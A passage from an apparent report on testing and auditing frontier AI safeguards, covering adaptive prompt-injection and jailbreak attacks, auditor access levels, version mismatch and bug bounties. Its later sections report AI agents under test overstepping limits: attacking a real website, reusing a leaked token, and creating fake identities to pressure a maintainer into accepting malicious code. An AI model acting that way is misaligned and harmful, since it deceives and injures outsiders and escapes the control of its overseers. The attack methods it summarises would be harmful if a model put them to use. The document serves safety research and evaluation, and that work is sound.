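The researchers mostly changed knowledge, effort and skill together. In the reinforcement-learning attacks, for example, the attacking model always received the paper's section describing the defence, so those results can't show how much the description helped.

For MELON, the researchers did measure the effect of the attacker's knowledge separately from the effect of effort. MELON runs an agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless instruction to summarise. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from planted text, so MELON flags it. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent's model, AgentDojo's fixed injection succeeded in 23% of cases. An evolutionary search given no information about MELON reached 76%. When the researchers gave the search a full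 description of the defence and its code, it soon found attacks that behaved differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

Searching therefore added 53 points, and knowing the design added 19. The sizes of these gains may depend on their order, because at most 24 points were left to gain when information about MELON was added to the search. Nobody measured how well an attack would do if someone who knew the design wrote it by hand and tried it once.

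More access doesn't always make an attack more successful. Against RPO, the white-box gradient search succeeded 96% of the time, while the reinforcement-learning attack, which used the model's token scores but not its gradients, succeeded 98%. Both rates are too close to 100% to show which attack was easier to carry out.

The search for attacks on the four filters received the filter's confidence score and verdict after every attempt. An ordinary user would see neither, and the researchers didn't repeat the search without them. The layered pipeline described earlier gives a better idea of how much such feedback helps, since the attack developed with it succeeded about twice as often as the one developed on a stand-in.

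### One attacker or five hundred

The researchers also compared the evolutionary search with the human competitors on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The search succeeded on 69% of them, while all 29 had at least one successful human competitor.

Much of that advantage came from the number of people attacking. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios, and the best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search. The other two did worse than the search. The collective figure matters to a developer who wants to know whether anyone will break a product, but it doesn't show that a typical person attacks better than a program. The researchers expect the search would also improve considerably if it could restart several times.

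The two also worked under different conditions. Competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but nobody told them that a defence might be running. The researchers recommend that companies tell human testers about every defence in the system.

Success rates per submission are even harder to interpret. With PromptGuard, 23.8% of submissions against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. A filter that withholds suspicious text should rarely make an attack more likely to work, so the increase probably reflects who entered each challenge and what they had already learned. In an open competition, a few experts can raise the rate by resubmitting a working attack, and many beginners can lower it.

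### Fifteen attempts instead of one

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) varied the attacker's number of attempts and its memory more systematically. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios, each of which gives an AI agent a job and something it must not do. For instance, one agent sorts support tickets and must not reveal a referral code in its replies. A second model, the attacker, writes text that the agent has to read, sees how the agent responds, and tries again, up to 15 times. The agent starts each attempt with no memory of the earlier ones.

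Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, for a total of 945 contests. On the first attempt, attacks succeeded against these models 0%, 0% and 1% of the time. After 15 attempts, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and still rising.

These figures don't show that the attackers learned anything. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 14% of the time, which is close to the result for Gemini. To test for learning, Jain and colleagues gave every attacker 15 attempts on three scenarios but let only some see their earlier attempts and the agent's replies. Attackers with this history won 13 of 36 contests, while those without it won none in 540 attempts. The numbers are small, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance, and the attackers differed only in the information they had.

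Attackers also won more often when the defending agent forgot each attempt (31 of 54 contests) than when it remembered them (17). Attackers whose instructions suited a continuing conversation did no better, winning 8. Testing a chatbot in one long conversation may therefore overstate its robustness to someone who keeps starting new ones.

The choice of attacker also affected what the tests found. Against Gemini, the best single attacking model found 24 different successful inputs, while all three together found 53. The three had three times as many contests, so part of the gain came from extra effort. Still, a developer who uses only one automated attacker will probably miss attacks that another would find. Jain and colleagues add that attacking models sometimes refuse to write an attack, and that human red teams can write it instead.

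### Looking for a planted objective

Access may matter more when testers are looking for something a model hides. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an "auditing game". They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective of getting high scores from the automatic graders used in its training, even where those graders scored answers in odd or mistaken ways. Four teams that didn't know the objective then had three days to find it.

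All three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

This is suggestive, but it is only one failure. If access had made no difference and one team in four had to fail, the team with the least access would have failed a quarter of the time. The three successful teams used tools that read the model's activations, but they could also search the training data, some of which described the graders' preferences, so the result doesn't show how they would have done with the weights alone.

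### How many hours does a jailbreak take?

As described earlier, experts at Britain's AI Security Institute needed 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak in the second test as in the first. According to the institute's December 2025 trends report, they used an already public attack in the first test, which took 10 minutes, but had to invent one in the second, which took more than seven hours. The rise therefore depends partly on whether someone had already published an attack that worked.

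The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Some jailbreaks make a model's answers much worse, but these drew out answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Davies said in his talk that the latest models from some companies took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while those from others took about five hours.

The Decoder reports that in the institute's 2026 tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, testers took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had given them, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The earlier seven-hour figure came from a biology test of another model, so the shorter time here doesn't mean that safeguards got weaker.

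Counting expert hours also leaves out automated work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the same team using a custom program to send thousands of prompts to a system until it gave instructions for making a lethal mixture. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such a technique could reduce the expert time needed for the next jailbreak even if the safeguards stay the same.

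The trends report doesn't specify whether its testers had the kinds of help that Anthropic and OpenAI gave them in 2025, such as filter scores or a pause in account bans. Without knowing this, readers can't tell how much longer an equally skilled outsider would need, or whether a rise in the reported times from one year to the next came from better safeguards or from less help for the testers.

Companies often report robustness in other units. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement against a given set of attacks, but it can't be converted into the hours an expert would need to find a new attack.

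### Is ordinary access enough for an audit?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that outside auditors need more than queries, even for a system that the public will only ever query. A model accepts too many possible inputs to try them all, so the results depend heavily on which ones the auditors think of. With queries alone, auditors also can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it or tell why a failure happened.

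With white-box access, auditors could search with gradients, fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities, and study its activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Querying the chatbot would only give the auditor examples. With access to the activations, the auditor could check whether they contain any trace of the user's politics. If there were none, the chatbot could hardly be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This would be stronger evidence than any number of queries, but a failure to find a trace might only mean that the tools weren't good enough. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such tools are imperfect.

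"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" also calls for auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documentation, training data, source code and the developer's own test results. These help auditors decide where to look.

When Google lobbied the EU over a draft of the AI Act in 2021, it said that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case for testing through queries. It argues that the results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice, that the same test works whatever is inside the system, and that overly broad access could expose trade secrets or help people exploit the system's weaknesses. But the paper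 treats black-box access as the minimum that auditors should get, so its position is closer to that of Casper and colleagues than it might seem.

The argument from faithfulness holds if auditors query the same version the public uses, with the same filters and account rules. Testing an early version without filters through a special interface is also black-box, but the argument does not apply to it.

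Later results support Casper and colleagues' conclusion better than one of its main premises, that gradients make attacks much more effective. In text attacks, a method without gradients did as well against RPO, and people who could only type prompts beat an automated search. Other help has made more difference, including feedback from each layer, a description of the defence and a record of earlier attempts. Fine-tuning has also revealed knowledge that prompts missed. An auditor who had to choose would probably gain more from these than from gradients, and a developer can provide most of them without handing over the model's weights.

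For auditors who need to work with a model's internals, Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that runs the auditors' programs on the developer's servers, or a secure room on the developer's premises. They think such measures could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level companies already accept from their employees.

### What do the rules require?

Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), the code asks companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, but the code doesn't explain what each would involve.

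It is more precise about time, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators often get much less. Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI models for deception, and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. That may be enough to find a jailbreak that takes seven hours of expert work, but Charnock and colleagues say evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed. But during a longer period the developer may keep changing the model, so the evaluators may end up testing something quite different from what the public gets.

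To make "appropriate" more concrete, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, which may include versions with filters off or without refusal training | Lists of safeguards and the instructions the deployed model receives | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, token probabilities and the filters' responses | Also filter thresholds and accuracy, and how the developer ran its own tests | A large increase in ability |
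| AL3 | Also gradients, full control of activations and direct tests of the filters | Also full internal test reports and red-team transcripts | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

They interpret the three levels as corresponding to the code's three standards, but they expect the standards to change.

The labels can still cause confusion because papers apply them differently. Charnock and colleagues count a helpful-only model as black-box access, because evaluators only send it queries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent assessments of AI companies, lists helpful-only models under outside-the-box access. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as white-box access, Charnock and colleagues as grey-box, and *Frontier AI Auditing* as outside-the-box. A rule that guaranteed "black-box access" could therefore entitle evaluators to the public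 product or to a model with no safeguards. Rules would be clearer if they listed what evaluators must receive, such as filter scores, a model without refusals or a period without account bans.

For now, outside evaluators mostly depend on the access developers choose to give them. *Frontier AI Auditing* says this is often only the ability to query a model, and cites the British and American government institutes' work with Anthropic and OpenAI as examples of deeper access. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

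## What is missed or put at risk when testers leave the deployed system?

Modified systems make attacks easier to find, but some faults exist only in the finished product, and developers often change the product after the tests. Running a version with reduced safeguards can also do harm. In the summer of 2026, such AI models broke into a real website and tried to deceive real people during tests that should have stayed inside a simulation.

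### Flaws that matter only in combination

In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the results. Early access had helped CAISI's team understand the product's architecture, but the team did its red teaming on the released version. It found two software flaws and at first thought other security measures would stop attackers from using either of them.

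The team then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, a form of indirect prompt injection, and the full chain worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

A tester who examined only the model or only the software around it would probably have reported little. A security review without the model would have found two bugs but no way to use them in an attack. A test of the model alone might have shown that planted text could mislead it, but not that this could give an attacker control of someone's session.

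A browser or a saved login gives attackers something new to use, so the earlier argument about filters that can only block doesn't apply to them. Testers who leave out either one miss the attacks that depend on it.

AISI found a simpler fault when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from end to end. OpenAI had configured the product in a way that sometimes let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation. A filter that does very well when tested separately still gives no protection on a route where the product never calls it. For example, a developer might connect a filter to typed messages but forget about uploaded files. Testers couldn't discover that omission from the filter's scores, or even its weights.

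Protection can also differ by design between ways of accessing the same model. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for signs that an agent is going beyond its user's instructions, and the monitor can pause or end a conversation. For some requests made through OpenAI's programming interfaces, the monitor can send an alert but can't pause the work, because nothing links the requests into one conversation. On another interface, OpenAI doesn't run this monitor at all. Someone who tested only in ChatGPT would overestimate the protection on these interfaces.

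### Which version did they test?

Developers usually keep changing a system during testing, partly because testers keep finding things to fix. By release, the version the testers attacked may no longer exist.

This happened with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, when AISI couldn't verify the safeguard updates that OpenAI made after the six-hour jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) attributes this to a configuration issue in the version OpenAI had provided. It also reports that the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from OpenAI's external red-teaming campaigns.

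Both statements can be true. OpenAI describes those campaigns separately from AISI's work and doesn't say whether the launch configuration also blocked AISI's jailbreak. Even if it did, OpenAI would only have confirmed that it could stop an attack it had already seen. AISI could have tried to adapt the jailbreak to the new safeguards. The updates would have achieved little if that had taken another six hours, but a lot if it had taken several weeks.

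For example, AISI tested the GPT-5.6 system in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards in response. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round, often within hours. Some worked for long agent tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

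If testers still need only hours after several rounds of repairs, the repairs have probably stopped particular attacks without making new ones much harder to find. OpenAI doesn't report how long testers needed in each round, which would help show whether the safeguards were improving. AISI's testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the filters' verdicts, so an outsider would probably need longer.

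OpenAI also measured how much one attack's success depended on the configuration. It took the best universal jailbreak from its own automated search and tried it on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks:

| Configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol | Success on CyberGym |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, with the safeguards in place during early red teaming | 10.0% |
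| Jailbreak, after further repairs | 0% |

The 83.0% shows that the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's abilities, and testers could learn this only with blocking switched off. It doesn't measure whether the attack would get past the safeguards. The 0% comes closest to describing the released system, but it applies to a single attack that OpenAI had studied before making the repairs.

OpenAI reduced the risk of a mismatch between the tested and deployed systems for the four private companies that also tested GPT-5.6. It gave them an interface that mirrored the product's behaviour and showed the monitor's reasoning and the filters' verdicts. This gave the testers more information without weakening the safeguards, so attacks found there should also work on the product, as long as the copy is accurate and OpenAI doesn't change the product afterwards.

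A model's name may not identify the version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* distinguishes between the July and August releases of GPT-5.6 Sol. When the August release came out, people using the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or in ChatGPT Work still had the July one. A report that testers had jailbroken "GPT-5.6 Sol" could therefore refer to either release.

Outside testers may also be unable to test any version before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, but it shares an underlying model with the generally available Claude Fable 5.1. AISI could have tested Fable 5.1 after release, as any customer could. But Fable blocks some work that Mythos allows, so testing it wouldn't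 have shown how well the Mythos safeguards work.

OpenAI reports that SecureBio and four private companies tested GPT-6 Astra for jailbreaks, but it mentions no government institute. The four companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which is encouraging. But AISI had jailbroken GPT-5.6 in every round, and the two models would be easier to compare if the same team had also tried to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra.

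### What can old jailbreaks show?

Developers often rerun old attacks to check that a new version has kept earlier protections, a practice software engineers call regression testing. It takes few resources, and developers can do it on the exact configuration they are about to release. Retraining a model or adjusting a filter can undo an earlier repair, and an old jailbreak that works again is clear evidence of this.

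A pass is much weaker evidence of safety. When OpenAI reran old jailbreaks on Astra and its safeguards, it found no material regressions. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks produced no successful attacks on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. Systematic variations on established attacks also failed, which suggests that the repairs covered more than the exact wording of the originals. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that regression tests alone would have missed. These made Astra help with exploit development, and OpenAI had to add further protections.

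Old attacks can also make progress look larger than it is. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of a large pool of attacks, and their failures are unrelated. A tester collects the attacks that beat the older model and tries them on the newer one. The older model fails on all of them because they were chosen that way, while the newer model fails on only 10%. The newer model looks far more robust, although the two are equally easy to attack.

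OpenAI's comparison of Astra with earlier models probably has some of this bias. Astra refused 97.3% of one set of jailbreak prompts for biological requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. Attacking models had written these prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says low scores for those models are therefore expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra. This helps to rule out that Astra had only learned to resist familiar attackers, but Astra still had the advantage of facing attacks aimed at other models.

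Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers who adapted to its replies over several turns, so much of the improvement is probably real. But the rise from 5.8% to 97.3% is a poor measure of how large the improvement is.

Tests based on past incidents have a similar limit. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, AI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation compromised another organisation's systems. OpenAI used the incident to design the decoy test mentioned at the start. GPT-5.6 Sol often went after the decoys, but Astra never did. However, AISI reported in September 2026 that Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models in AISI's simulations. The two tests put the model in different situations, so the results don't contradict each other. A developer who ran only the decoy test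 could easily have concluded that Astra had stopped behaving this way.

### When a test reaches the real internet

In July 2026, AISI had seven models try to break into simulated computer networks in 122 runs. It had the developers' cyber filters switched off to measure what the models could do at their best, and gave them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

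In ten of the runs, agents acted outside the simulation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

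OpenAI (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public view and registered accounts with outside services. The model also made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, although the setup didn't work. It took these actions while attempting its task, but the task didn't require any of them.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped from its test environment. Their instructions listed the networks they could attack and some that were off limits, but didn't cover how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds. But agents sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions.

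The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. Staff then contained it within about an hour. AISI had no dedicated monitoring of the evaluation as it ran.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card, first published on 9 July, mentions an earlier, milder case in which the model, given an impossible task, ran code on an external service and set off a security alert at AISI.

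Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, meant to keep its exercises off the internet and told the models that they had no access, but a misconfiguration connected them anyway. In one exercise, the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. A model exploited a basic flaw in that site, then found and used credentials to operate it, apparently because it treated the site as part of the exercise. As of early August, Irregular had found no impact beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way.

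It isn't clear how many of these events the missing filters would have prevented. Developers design cyber filters mainly to stop users from misusing a model, but in these cases the models went beyond what the testers had asked for. Based on retrospective testing, however, OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, switching off a safeguard for a test can also remove protection from people who have nothing to do with the test.

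These events were too few, and happened under conditions too unusual, to show how often the public versions would behave this way. But the same underlying models run behind filters in products, and a test with every filter on might never have revealed that they would deceive people to finish a task. Testing the weakened configuration put outsiders at risk, but it also gave developers a finding they needed.

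Testers could probably have discovered much the same thing more safely. AISI now requires a positive reason for giving agents internet access. It is also building finer network controls, monitoring that can stop an agent during a run, and extra checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. It published an update on these changes and the remaining work on 1 October. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. Irregular tested Astra without public internet access. Ticong reports that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring.

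An agent that these precautions stop from downloading tools may seem less capable than one in the hands of a real attacker, so AISI wants controls that limit internet access without always removing it. Pausing evaluations prevents accidents but delays the discovery of flaws.

### Detailed access can leak

The information that helps testers would also help attackers. Attackers could immediately use a list of unrepaired jailbreaks, and they could learn how to evade a monitor by reading its written reasoning. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal safeguards reports, partly because the full versions contain details that attackers could use. Every outside team that receives such details adds people and computers through which they could leak.

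AI agents can reveal information too. In April 2026, AISI reported on an experiment that put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sealed-off part of its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its human operators, and a timeline of some of AISI's research. An agent with internet access could have passed this on.

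Some leaks are easier to repair than others. A well-designed filter should still give some protection after attackers learn roughly how it works (Kerckhoffs's principle). A developer can usually block a leaked jailbreak, though probably not before someone has used it. But nobody can recall a helpful-only model once its weights have leaked, so letting testers query such a model on the developer's servers is much safer than sending them a copy.

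### Bug bounties, staged access and a final check

One way to keep testing the deployed system is to offer a bug bounty, a reward for outsiders who report flaws. Participants attack the version in use, with its current filters, settings and account rules, so their results are current when reported. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI suggest that the bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic could help keep safeguards effective after deployment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

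A bounty's rules affect which flaws it finds. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticises OpenAI for requiring safety flaws to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent would only just have met this standard. An attack that works one time in ten would not qualify, but someone who made 20 independent attempts would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

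The same critic counts only six rewards since the programme began in July 2025 and puts the average payout over the latest three months at $250, the minimum. The critic thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but suggests that too few people may know about the programme. AISI's success with GPT-5.6 is a reason to take the second explanation seriously, because it shows that skilled testers could still find serious flaws. Bounty hunters also usually lack the filter verdicts and monitor reasoning that AISI had, so a small number of reports is weak evidence that few flaws remain.

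Developers can also release a system in stages, so that fewer people can misuse a flaw that testers missed. OpenAI first gave Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for verified defenders. But releasing in stages also creates more deployed systems to test. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 92% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits with Daybreak Blue, compared with 2.4% without it. A red team that attacked only the standard version would learn little about what a criminal could do with a stolen Daybreak account. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security, and testers would need to attack that as well.

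A final check on the release configuration deals most directly with version mismatch. Testers rerun every attack that worked on an earlier or modified version on the system the public will get, through each interface the public will use. They need to try each attack many times, because one that works a tenth of the time needs 29 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. They also need time to adapt the attacks that fail, because otherwise the check is only a regression test.

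The check should also include harmless requests. SecureBio tested Astra with a set of safeguards in place, and the system refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. Testing the model without its safeguards could not have produced either result.

Time is the main practical problem. A configuration mistake can use up the last days before a launch, and any later change to the safeguards makes part of the result outdated. Developers can automatically rerun known attacks after each update, but skilled testers still have to look for new ones. AISI's experience with GPT-5.6 suggests that this search can take only a few hours.
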